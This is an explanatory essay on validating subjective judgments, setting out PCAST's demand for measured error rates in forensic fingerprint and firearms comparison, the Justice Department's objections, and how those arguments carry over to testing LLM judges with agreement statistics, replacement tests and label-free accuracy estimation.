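The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An examiner who makes no mistakes in 100 tests could therefore still have an error rate of 3%. In the FBI's follow-up, examiners reached a conclusion on 476 different-finger pairs without a false identification, so the bound was 0.63%, or about 1 in 160. The approximation is a little too high when there are few tests. With ten tests and no errors, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. To show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without an error.

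The second study that PCAST relied on came from the Miami-Dade police department in 2014. Its examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. This rate is about 25 times the FBI study's, even though the Miami-Dade pairs should have been easier, because the researchers had not searched a large database for lookalikes. They thought that 35 of the errors were probably clerical. Without those errors, the bound would be 1 in 73. PCAST refused to remove them, because researchers who choose which errors count after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. A clerical error can also lead to a wrong conclusion.

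Chance can't explain a gap this large. A confidence bound accounts for the limited number of comparisons within one study, but not for the different examiners, prints and procedures another study would use. Someone who had seen only the FBI study would have thought a rate of 1 in 24 practically impossible.

The gap greatly affects the weight of a match. PCAST gives the sensitivity in the FBI study as 92.5%, which is 100% minus the wrongful exclusions and so counts inconclusive verdicts as identifications. The study's totals imply that examiners identified only about 61% of the same-finger pairs with good enough latent prints. Dividing this by the study's false positive rate, with inconclusive results included in both, gives a weight of about 400. The Miami-Dade false positive rate on the same basis is 3.0%, so the weight would be about 20 if its examiners were equally sensitive. If a suspect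 is one of 100 people equally likely to have left a print, a match would raise the probability that the print is the suspect's from 1% to about 80% at the FBI study's rates, but only to about 17% at Miami-Dade's.

### Newer fingerprint studies

The FBI has since replaced the database that the 2011 study used. Noblis, the non-profit that helped run that study, has written instructions for a new test. Its *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022) explains that a search now covers 1.28 billion fingers instead of 580 million, so it can find closer lookalikes, which might mislead more examiners.

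Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They assigned 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, 80 from different fingers and 20 from the same finger. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners did not know these proportions. Of the 11,394 responses to different-finger pairs, 0.2% were false identifications. The rate is roughly 0.3% if only conclusive responses are counted, as PCAST did. Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of the same-finger pairs. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased the rate of false identifications.

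One participant made most of the false identifications. Without that person, the rate would have been at most about half as high, and with two or three more like them, it would have been several times higher. PCAST's formula for its bounds treats each comparison as an independent test. But when a few people make most of the errors, the uncertainty depends on the number of examiners as well as the number of comparisons, and it is wider than the formula's bounds.

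Palm prints appear to be harder to judge. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a black-box study in which 226 examiners judged pairs from a set of 526. Their false positive rate was 0.7% and their false negative rate was 9.5%. Examiners in all these studies seem to prefer missing a true match to declaring a false one.

### PCAST's verdicts

PCAST applied its requirement to six methods and reviewed the Justice Department's case for a seventh, hair comparison.

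| Method | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Tests of each step | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Tests of some software within a limited range | Subjective interpretation not valid; some software valid for three people if the smallest contributor supplies at least 20% of the DNA |
| Fingerprints | Two black-box studies, with bounds of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 | Valid if the expert reports these rates |
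| Firearms | One suitable black-box study, with a bound of 1 in 46 | Falls short |
| Bitemarks | No suitable black-box study; false positive rates in other studies typically above 10% | Far from valid, with poor prospects |
| Matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe | No suitable study | Not valid |
| Hair under a microscope | Older studies with serious flaws; DNA contradicted 11% of matches | Validity not established |

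The verdicts depend on how many studies there were as well as on their results. The firearms study had a lower bound than Miami-Dade's fingerprint study, but firearms analysis fell short because nobody had reproduced the result. (Researchers have since tested firearms examiners again, for example in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*.)

PCAST was somewhat generous to fingerprint analysis by its own standards. It says that a reliable method should certainly have a false positive rate below 5%, and Miami-Dade's upper bound is 5.4%. It also asks for separate groups to reach similar conclusions, but the false positive rates in these two studies differed by a factor of 25. PCAST dealt with this by saying that an expert who testifies to a fingerprint match should state that there are only two suitable studies, give both upper bounds, and add that the rate in real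 cases may be higher because the examiners in the studies knew they were being tested.

### The addendum and later reviews

Many forensic organisations rejected the report, and the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies. PCAST invited its critics to send those studies. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed, and the Justice Department eventually said that the department had nothing to add. In its addendum, PCAST (2017) kept its verdicts and stated its central claim more strongly. It said that testing is the only way to show that a subjective method works, whereas some critics had treated testing as the best of several ways.

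A committee of hair and fibre specialists accepted that nobody knew the error rate for hair comparison, but said that this did not make the discipline any less scientific. PCAST held that hair comparison lacked a scientific foundation precisely because its error rate was unknown. The committee had cited a century of research on how hair varies between people, but none of it measured how often an examiner wrongly matches two similar hairs. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, a 2025 paper that treats validity as a matter of degree, makes a similar distinction for fingerprints. It lists a growing literature on lifting prints, measuring image quality and building statistical models, but describes this work as less relevant to whether examiners' decisions are valid.

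PCAST applied the same rule to software. In a New York murder case, two programs for interpreting DNA mixtures gave different answers about whether a sample contained a contribution of about 1% from the defendant. Mark Perlin, who developed one of them, argued that testing was unnecessary because his program's mathematics made it impossible to implicate the wrong person. PCAST answered that the mathematics was sound but relied on assumptions about DNA profiles that might be false, so the program still needed testing.

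Faigman, Scurich and Albright (2023) argue in *Scientific Guidelines for Evaluating the Validity of Forensic Feature-Comparison Methods* for a broader standard that includes error rates. They think courts should judge forensic methods as applied scientists judge any invention. A method should have a plausible theory of why it works, well-designed studies, results that others can reproduce, and a valid way to reason from results for a group to the case at hand. The last criterion adds to PCAST's requirement because a false positive rate of 1 in 604 is an average over many examiners and prints, and it may be far too low for a smudged print or a careless examiner.

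PCAST also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, to review forensic methods regularly. NIST's 2023 review of bitemark analysis largely agreed with PCAST. It found no adequate support for the ideas that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern accurately, or that examiners can interpret the marks reliably. NIST's 2021 draft review of DNA mixtures found that laboratories had tested their methods but had published too little of the data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were.

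### The same demand in medicine

Some fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often act on experience and judgement without firm evidence. PCAST replied that doctors act with a patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no law holds their methods to the standard of reliability that the rules of evidence set for expert testimony.

A better comparison is with medical tests, whose accuracy researchers routinely measure. Many of these tests are as subjective as a fingerprint comparison, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan or a pathologist's reading of a tissue sample. Researchers who study their accuracy can follow STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist first published in 2003 and revised in 2015. STARD asks them to:

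- describe both the test and the reference standard that supplies the true diagnosis
- say whether the people reading the test knew the true diagnosis
- explain how they handled unclear results
- give the full table of test results against true diagnoses
- report estimates of accuracy with confidence intervals.

STARD calls for researchers to report nearly everything needed to calculate PCAST's bounds, including for tests that rely on expert judgment. It demands less than PCAST does, though, because it covers only how to report an accuracy study and doesn't forbid doctors to use a test that nobody has studied.

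### What the demand means for LLM judges

PCAST's argument applies to LLM judges with little change. A judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not reflect how the model reached the verdict. Access to the model's weights doesn't help either, because they contain no readable rule for when an answer is "complete". An evaluator therefore has to test the judge as a black box, as the FBI tested its examiners.

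Such a test takes much less work than the FBI's. Ulery and colleagues needed 169 professionals to judge about 100 pairs each over several weeks. An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers in a few hours and regrade them all whenever the evaluators change the prompt. Evaluators still need reference labels, but they can make some by inserting errors into correct answers.

A measured error rate is also more directly useful for an LLM grader than for a fingerprint examiner. A fingerprint study estimates an average error rate across many examiners, so PCAST wants each examiner to take regular proficiency tests as well. In most LLM evaluations, one model with one prompt grades every answer, so evaluators can test the same grader that produces the score, as long as neither the model nor the prompt changes.

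To meet PCAST's standard, evaluators would have to publish the counts behind both error rates, along with an upper bound on the rate of whichever error could do more harm. In court that error is a false match, and for a safety judge it is usually a missed unsafe response. The safety judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* missed about 13% of the unsafe responses in its test, but by PCAST's method the true rate could be as high as about 18%.

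Most of the checks that benchmark designers now publish would still fail one of PCAST's criteria, because the designers test their own judges. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the paper's authors even supplied the reference labels. The FBI's fingerprint study had a similar weakness. PCAST accepted the study as evidence but asked that people with no stake in the outcome help run future ones.

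## The case that training, standards and cross-examination can suffice

Many prosecutors and forensic scientists reject the idea that a subjective judgment needs a measured error rate. They argue that a court has to decide whether one examiner was right about one print, and that an average over other examiners and prints doesn't settle that. The examiner's training and notes, a colleague's second opinion and the answers given under cross-examination all concern the case itself.

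The US Department of Justice set out this view in a January 2021 statement, after several courts had cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. The Department objected that comparing patterns isn't measurement, that no single set of criteria decides whether a method is valid, and that black-box studies aren't the only source of error rates.

### Whether comparison is measurement

PCAST classed forensic comparison as metrology, the science of measurement, and cited that field's international vocabulary. The Department of Justice replied that the vocabulary contradicts PCAST. The vocabulary defines measurement as a way of obtaining quantities and excludes "nominal" properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. Examiners compare features by eye and report their conclusions in words such as "identification" or "exclusion". The department argued that if examiners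 aren't measuring anything, PCAST's criteria for testing measurement methods have limited relevance to them.

The department seems to be right about the word, but little follows from it. Verdicts in words can still be wrong, and testers can count how often they are. The vocabulary's examples of nominal properties include the sequence of amino acids in a protein, and a laboratory that reads such sequences still needs to know how often it misreads them. PCAST's addendum bases its demand for testing on the principle that any empirical claim needs an empirical test, and that principle doesn't depend on the label. The department itself says the label has no bearing on whether a court may admit the evidence.

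The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 chief prosecutors, went further in a letter to President Obama, arguing that comparison methods are "technical" or "specialized" knowledge, for which US law doesn't require scientific validity. It accused PCAST of choosing the word "metrology" to bring these methods under the stricter rule for science. It also said that experts should testify about error rates and juries should resolve questions about them.

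The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for US judges, answers that technical testimony must be reliable too. It then repeats PCAST's question of how anyone can show that an experience-based method gives right answers without testing it. Many of the organisations that replied to PCAST thought testing unnecessary, but none named another way to show this.

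The association's letter cites over 40 published studies in support of firearms comparison, but defends bitemark analysis largely by describing the dentists' medical training, specific criteria and board examinations. If those were enough to support a method, they would support bitemark analysis as well as fingerprint comparison. Yet NIST's review found no adequate support for the main assumptions of bitemark analysis.

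### What else could validate a method

The Department of Justice accepts that PCAST's six criteria for a good black-box study are uncontroversial. It objects that PCAST requires all six and gives no weight to a study that misses one.

PCAST compared its requirements to those for drug trials and cited guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which the department points out is explicitly non-binding. The agency's definition of valid evidence for medical devices includes partly controlled studies, well-documented case histories and substantial experience with a device already on sale. ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires only that validation be extensive enough for the method's use. For methods that depend on interpretation, the UK's forensic regulator accepts a mix of blind confirmation by a second examiner, comparisons between laboratories, and tests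 of competence.

This is a fair complaint about rigidity. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) was less rigid in its 2017 review of fingerprint analysis. It considered every study of examiners' accuracy, on the principle that studies with different weaknesses can support one another. According to *Up to the Courts* (Skene, 2018), the AAAS agreed with PCAST that the evidence supports the basic validity of fingerprint comparison.

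The alternatives overlap with PCAST's demand, however. A test of competence gives an examiner items with known answers, as a black-box study does. Australia's laboratory accreditor, which the department also quotes, comes close to describing such a study when it says that a subjective method can be valid if examiners repeatedly get correct results on "positive and negative known tests".

Pooling imperfect studies also works only if their flaws differ. The department lists about 20 studies of firearms examiners and concludes that their false positive rates range from 0% to just over 1%. Some used a closed set, in which the gun that fired each bullet was always among the candidates, so an examiner could do well by choosing the closest candidate even if the match was poor. PCAST found that closed-set studies had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive verdicts more than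 100-fold.

The department defends these studies by pointing out that they used guns manufactured one after another, whose marks are unusually alike, and that real evidence also reaches laboratories in groups. Both points are reasonable, but neither fixes the main flaw, which is that a closed-set study never includes the situation where an innocent suspect is most at risk, when the police have the suspect's gun but not the one that fired the bullet.

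Some of the department's figures aren't false positive rates. In one study, examiners made three wrong identifications and 178 right ones. The department lists the error rate as 1.7%, which is the share of identifications that were wrong (3 out of 181). The department doesn't give the number of different-gun comparisons. With 100 of them, the false positive rate would be 3%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.3%.

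### An average rate and a single case

The third objection is the strongest. The Department of Justice argues that an error rate depends on who took part in the study, how hard the items were, how cautious the participants were and how the researchers counted unclear answers. It quotes the psychologist Itiel Dror, who warns that an average rate for an average expert in an average case may mislead people about a particular examiner. The AAAS thought it unreasonable to reduce fingerprint errors to "a single number or even a single set of numbers".

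A 1996 National Research Council report on DNA evidence says that a court should ask whether the laboratory made a critical error in the case before it. A laboratory that discovers an error investigates and corrects the cause, so its past error rate will probably differ from its future rate. The report recommends that anyone who doubts a result have the evidence tested again.

An average error rate can differ greatly from the rates of individual examiners. In one large firearms study, a few examiners had high false positive rates while most had much lower ones. Suppose that 95 out of 100 examiners wrongly match 1 in 1,000 different-source pairs, and that the other five wrongly match 1 in 20. The average is then about 1 in 290, more than three times the rate of most examiners and about one-fourteenth the rate of the other five.

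Now suppose an examiner judges 50 different-source pairs as difficult as those in real cases. If the examiner makes no mistakes, the probability of being one of the weak five falls from 5% to about 0.4%, and the expected error rate falls to about 1 in 830. A single mistake raises the expected rate to about 1 in 100.

As the department says, evidence about one examiner can therefore matter more than the average. But the calculation has to start from how many examiners are weak and how often each group errs. Only tests with known answers can supply those figures, and the 50 pairs were also a test of that kind.

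The department goes further and cites the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who argue that any event belongs to countless groups with different rates, and that the only objective group is the event itself. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could use past results to judge a single case. The department doesn't apply the argument consistently. It says that error rates from black-box studies cannot be generalised to other laboratories, examiners and cases, but it also treats the low average across firearms studies as a sign that "examiners are very accurate".

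The National Academies handle the problem better by asking for both kinds of evidence. Tests show that a method works on a certain range of material, and the case file shows whether the examiner applied it properly within that range. A competent examiner using a sound method can still apply it outside that range, for instance by identifying a print more smudged than any in the studies. Notes and reports help a court check for this, but they can't show that the method is accurate, because an examiner can carefully document every step of a procedure that gives wrong answers.

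### Second examiners

A second opinion is the most promising of the proposed safeguards, and some direct evidence supports it. The Department of Justice notes that researchers in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study sent 17 of the 42 false identifications to other examiners. Of the 15 verdicts returned, 13 disagreed with the identification and two were inconclusive. In the FBI's repeat test, examiners also did not repeat any of the four false identifications they saw again.

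Fifteen verdicts is a small sample, so by PCAST's method second examiners could still be missing up to about 18% of such errors. Even at that rate, they would reduce Miami-Dade's false positive rate from 1 in 24 to about 1 in 130. This estimate may be optimistic, since most of the study's errors were probably clerical, and clerical errors are easier to catch than misreadings of difficult prints.

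The second examiners in Miami-Dade also worked under unbiased conditions, which casework often lacks. In *State v. French G. Lee*, Rabner (2026) recounts how defence counsel in a New Jersey burglary case objected that the second examiner already knows what the first one concluded. Someone who knows that a colleague has declared a match may find it harder to disagree.

The National Academies add that even blind checks would presumably show mostly whether a result repeats, not whether it is accurate. The Miami-Dade figures provide some evidence of accuracy, but only because the researchers knew which identifications were false. The best evidence that second opinions work therefore comes from a black-box study.

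### Training and proficiency tests

Skene compares fingerprint and firearms examiners with car mechanics to explain when experience is a good sign of accuracy. A mechanic who wrongly blames the fuel pump discovers her mistake as soon as she replaces it and tries to start the car. Once she has worked this way for years, a court could reasonably trust her diagnoses. The examiners rarely get such feedback, and research in several professions has found that experience without feedback makes people more confident but not more accurate.

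Examiners can also mistake convictions for feedback on their accuracy. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, once asked a firearms examiner for his method's error rate. The examiner said it was zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". But his testimony may have contributed to those convictions.

Skene accepts that training improves some skills even without feedback, such as finding features in a complex pattern and comparing them. An experienced examiner may therefore be good at judging how closely two prints resemble each other. But an examiner can't learn from experience alone how often prints from different people resemble each other that closely.

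Proficiency tests are meant to measure examiners' accuracy on items with known answers, but according to Skene, most contain items that their designers expect every competent examiner to get right. If weak examiners pass almost as often as good ones, a pass barely changes the estimate in the worked example above. The National Academies cite a study by the law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, who reviewed 20 years of fingerprint proficiency tests. They found "surprisingly high rates of false positive identifications" and concluded that credentials and experience are often poor guides to proficiency. A court assessing an examiner's proficiency should therefore ask for results on realistic tests before it asks about credentials and experience.

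### Cross-examination

The New Jersey Attorney General's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026) defends the fingerprint testimony in the burglary case and describes safeguards that worked about as well as anyone could expect. The examiner had worked in the field since 1999 and estimated he had examined tens of thousands of prints. To limit bias, he had learned only the case name and the type of crime beforehand. He called his conclusion an opinion and agreed that parts of the method are subjective. The judge told the jurors twice that they didn't have to accept expert testimony.

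Defence counsel also asked the examiner about a study in which the error rate "could be as high as 5.4 percent". That is PCAST's upper bound for the Miami-Dade study, so this part of the cross-examination depended on a measured error rate. The state also relied on measured rates, arguing that fingerprinting had better ones than other techniques the court had called highly accurate. In June 2026 the state's supreme court unanimously ordered a hearing on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable, without taking a view on the outcome.

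Skene argues that cross-examination needs such figures. Jurors know from their own lives how people misremember or mishear, so a lawyer can expose an ordinary witness's mistakes. But jurors have no experience of comparing fingerprints, and neither they nor the lawyer can observe the examiner's judgement. Without an error rate, jurors are likely to rely on how confident the expert sounds and what they already believe about forensic science.

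### Rubrics, strong judges and spot checks

None of these forensic documents discusses LLM judges, so applying their argument to AI evaluation is an inference. An evaluator who hasn't measured a judge's error rate could say that the judge follows a detailed rubric, that it is one of the best models available and that the team has checked some of its verdicts. These points roughly correspond to an examiner's professional standards, credentials and second opinions.

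A rubric reduces the judge's discretion, but the judge can still misapply it. In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded with ten-point checklists and still gave credit for about a tenth of the points that were absent. A model's general ability doesn't guarantee accurate grading either. Claude and Gemini are both highly capable, but their ratings of crisis handling differed widely, and Keeman and Keeman needed a psychologist's ratings to suggest which was closer to the truth.

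A second opinion may help less in AI grading than in fingerprint work. The FBI's examiners made their few false identifications on different pairs of prints, whereas the two judges in *SciIntBench* mostly disagreed with the human majority on the same responses.

Spot checks are more useful. If people grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, they are already measuring its error rate, and the evaluators only have to publish the counts. The sample must contain enough right and wrong answers. If a team checks 50 answers and finds no mistakes by the judge, but only ten of the answers were wrong, the judge could still be passing up to 26% of wrong answers. Evaluators can also publish every answer with the judge's verdict so that critics can regrade them, which is more thorough cross-examination than a court can usually offer.

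The argument about averages, the best one in the forensic debate, is much weaker here because a trial concerns one defendant, while a benchmark score is an average over many answers. Readers need the judge's average error rates on those answers to interpret the score. The argument is strong again when someone acts on a single verdict, such as a company that suspends a user because a judge flagged one conversation. The company can use the judge's error rates to decide how much to trust the flag initially, but a person still has to read the conversation.

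## The case that many graded questions have no single right answer

Both sides of the forensic dispute assume that every comparison has a true answer. A bullet either came from a particular gun or it didn't, even if nobody ever finds out which. But on many of the questions that LLM judges grade, such as whether a reply is helpful or toxic, two careful people can disagree without either being wrong.

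A judge's error rate then depends on whose verdicts the evaluators treat as true. Suppose a judge passes 80 of 100 replies as helpful. One panel of experts takes "helpful" to mean that a reply solves the user's problem, and passes the same 80. A second panel takes it to mean that a reply answers the question, and passes 95, including those 80. The judge makes no errors by the first panel's labels, but by the second panel's it wrongly fails 15 of 95 good replies, which gives it a sensitivity of 84%. An evaluator who corrects the score for the judge's errors will get 80% with the first set of labels and 95% with the second.

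*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two reasons a question can lack a single right answer. A task is ambiguous if the instructions give too little context to tell what a speaker meant. For example, the same remark can be an insult from a stranger and a joke from a friend. A task is vague if nobody has properly defined a central concept, such as "stereotype". More skilled graders don't solve either problem. More context can settle an ambiguous case, but a vague one needs a decision about what the concept should cover.

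The objection doesn't apply to graded questions that have a single right answer, such as whether a cited paper exists. Maths questions are another example, and the answers to them that GPT-4 mistakenly accepted in the MT-Bench tests were wrong under any interpretation.

### Forced choices and response sets

Evaluators usually choose an LLM judge by having several people rate each item, merging their ratings into one label, and picking the model that best matches those labels. Each rater has to give one answer per item, even if two seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and compares it with a response set, where raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

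Imagine that 100 people rate a comment. Thirty think that only "toxic" is reasonable, 40 think that only "not toxic" is, and 30 accept both and would toss a coin if they had to choose. On average, a forced choice gives 45 votes for "toxic" and 55 for "not toxic". Evaluators can combine the ratings in four ways:

| What raters give | How evaluators combine it | Result for this comment |
|---|---|---|
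| One answer | Take the most common answer | Not toxic |
| One answer | Keep the share choosing each answer | Toxic 45%, not toxic 55% |
| Every reasonable answer | Keep each answer that at least half accept | Both |
| Every reasonable answer | Keep the share accepting each answer | Toxic 60%, not toxic 70% |

Suppose 45 of 100 raters label a comment "toxic" and 55 label it "not toxic", but enough of the 55 find both labels reasonable that at least half of all raters would accept "toxic". A moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should remove this one, but the usual label is "not toxic". The moderator can't tell from the split which labels each rater would accept, because the split would be the same if every rater accepted only the label they chose. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this loss of information is unavoidable unless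 the task has an option for every combination of answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. A judge may accept the same answers as people do, but when "toxic" and "not toxic" both fit, it always picks "toxic" and people usually pick "not toxic". Its forced choices will then often differ from theirs, so agreement partly measures whether the judge breaks ties as people do.

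To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They picked the best judge by each measure of agreement, then checked how well it did two practical jobs, making the same filtering decisions as people and estimating how many outputs had a given property. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

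In an earlier version of the study, which had eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on the toxicity task by forced-choice agreement. When the judges were measured against response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

These figures are worst cases, and they depend on an assumption about people. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets by assuming how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They measured this probability for the judge models by asking each model both kinds of question ten times per item. It varied greatly, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 when models rated the fluency of summaries. They then tried the same range of values for people.

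The best forced-choice measure was a form of KL divergence, which compares the distribution of people's answers with the judge's. Selecting judges with this measure worked nearly as well as selecting them with response sets until the assumed value for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Simpler measures, such as the share of matching labels, led to worse judges even at low values. Evaluators who keep the full distribution of votes may therefore lose little by using forced-choice answers, provided that people rarely find two answers reasonable.

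Errors remained even when Guerdan and colleagues assumed that people never accept two answers, because the LLM judges still accepted two. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out best on one forced-choice measure, but its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than the estimate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge for estimating that share.

These simulations don't show how often real raters accept several answers. Evaluators can find out for their own task by asking a few people both kinds of question. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

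### What agreement statistics measure

When no true answer is available, evaluators usually report how well graders agree. A plain percentage can be very misleading if most items get the same verdict. Suppose two graders each pass 95 of 100 replies but never fail the same one. They agree on 90% of the replies, yet they have no common view of which replies are bad. Cohen's kappa reveals this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

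kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each grader failed 5% of replies at random, both would pass a given reply with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, and both would fail it with a probability of 0.0025, so they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 90% of the time, slightly less than chance, which gives a kappa of (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05.

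Accurate graders can still have a low kappa. If two graders make independent errors and each grades 95% of good items and 95% of bad items correctly, they agree on 90.5% of items, whatever share of them is bad. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the items are bad but 0.14 if only 1% are, because most of the items that either grader flags are then false alarms. A kappa from a test with many failures is therefore a poor guide to the kappa to expect where failures are rare.

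Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but works with any number of graders and with missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

On a five-point scale, alpha can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For the two graders who never fail the same reply, alpha is also about −0.05.

Neither coefficient shows why people disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, list untrained or unsuitable annotators, unclear guidelines and the subjective nature of some tasks as reasons. Better training or guidelines can help with the first two, but people who have both may still disagree about a subjective question.

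### Whether a judge can replace a person

No fixed level of agreement shows that a judge is good enough. A judge that matches the majority verdict 70% of the time is doing well if individual people match that verdict 65% of the time, but badly if they match it 95% of the time. Calderon and colleagues therefore proposed a test that compares the judge with people directly, which requires at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items.

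The evaluators set one annotator aside and compare how closely that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. They calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge, and repeat this for every annotator. The judge beats an annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the extra cost of human labour. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

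The allowance makes the test lenient. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With the 0.2 allowance and enough items, a judge that does at least as well as an expert on 75% of them can count as beating an expert who does at least as well as the judge on 90%. That may be a reasonable trade for cheap research labels, but it is harder to justify in a safety evaluation, where evaluators hire experts because they need the extra accuracy.

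Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was a set of MT-Bench comparisons, even though Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. A judge can fail without being worse than people, because passing requires a statistically significant advantage after the allowance, and a small sample can be too small to show one.

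A pass on a whole dataset can also hide weaknesses. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features that depend on colour, but the models did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%, so a human alpha of 0.87 may fall only to about 0.86, but a human alpha of 0.20 may fall to 0.12.

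Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. When each judge used its best prompt, the figure rose to 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

With the standard prompt, no judge passed on a dataset about loneliness. Alpha among the people was 0.90, and it fell to 0.61 when the best judge replaced one of them. The people agreed almost completely, so a lack of single right answers can't explain the judges' failure there.

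One dataset, of labelled photographs, also had answers from outside the panel, so Omar and colleagues could compare their test's results with accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when a true answer exists, but it can't show what a pass means for questions without one.

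Passing the test means least when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when people's alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was higher. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between two generated outputs fall below this threshold, including those for videos (0.04) and synthetic speech (0.01). Comparisons between models often rely on such preferences. A judge that passes the test on these datasets can replace a person without changing the results much, but it may be that neither is measuring anything people share.

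Replacement tests also favour the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks where annotators choose a category, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on their measure for comparing judges. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from two groups with different views and found that a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. Favouring the majority suits an evaluator who wants one label per item, but it is a serious fault if, for example, the smaller group is the people the toxic comments are about. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately against each group. If evaluators don't know who belongs to which group, they can fail any judge that raises agreement too much, since it may be hiding real differences of opinion.

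A judge that passes is roughly as good as one more person from the same pool. Its error rate remains unknown, and if everyone in the pool makes the same mistake, the judge can pass by making it too.

### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

Statisticians have long tried to estimate error rates without knowing the true answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) considered patient records, in which observers may record the same fact differently. Their method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority answer, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

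The method works because accurate graders tend to agree with one another. In the simplest case, the graders make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on good and bad items. A grader's Youden's J is then twice its accuracy minus one, and for any two graders

2 × agreement − 1 = J of the first × J of the second

Graders with accuracies of 90% and 80% have J values of 0.8 and 0.6, so they agree on 74% of items. But an evaluator who sees only this agreement rate can't tell whether the accuracies are 90% and 80% or both about 85%.

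Adding a third grader lets the evaluator work out the first grader's accuracy without any reference labels. If the third grader is 70% accurate, it agrees with the first grader on 66% of items and with the second on 62%. The left-hand side of the formula is then 0.48 for the first and second graders, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 gives 0.64, which is the square of the first grader's J. J is therefore 0.8, so the first grader is 90% accurate.

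In practice, sensitivity and specificity differ, and the base rate is unknown. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) shows that two judges aren't enough to estimate all of these. Their verdicts supply three numbers, two pass rates and a measure of how often the judges pass the same items, but there are five unknowns, since each judge has its own sensitivity and specificity. Three judges supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. The evaluator must also assume that each judge does better than chance. Without that assumption, the same verdicts would fit equally well if every true answer were reversed.

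Shared errors can make the calculation badly wrong. If three judges are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, each pair agrees on 68% of items. Suppose two of them instead share an underlying model and agree on 90%, while the third still agrees with each of them on 68%. The formula then gives about 95% accuracy for the two similar judges and 70% for the third, although all three are still 80% accurate. The evaluator would mistake the shared errors for accuracy and trust the independent judge least.

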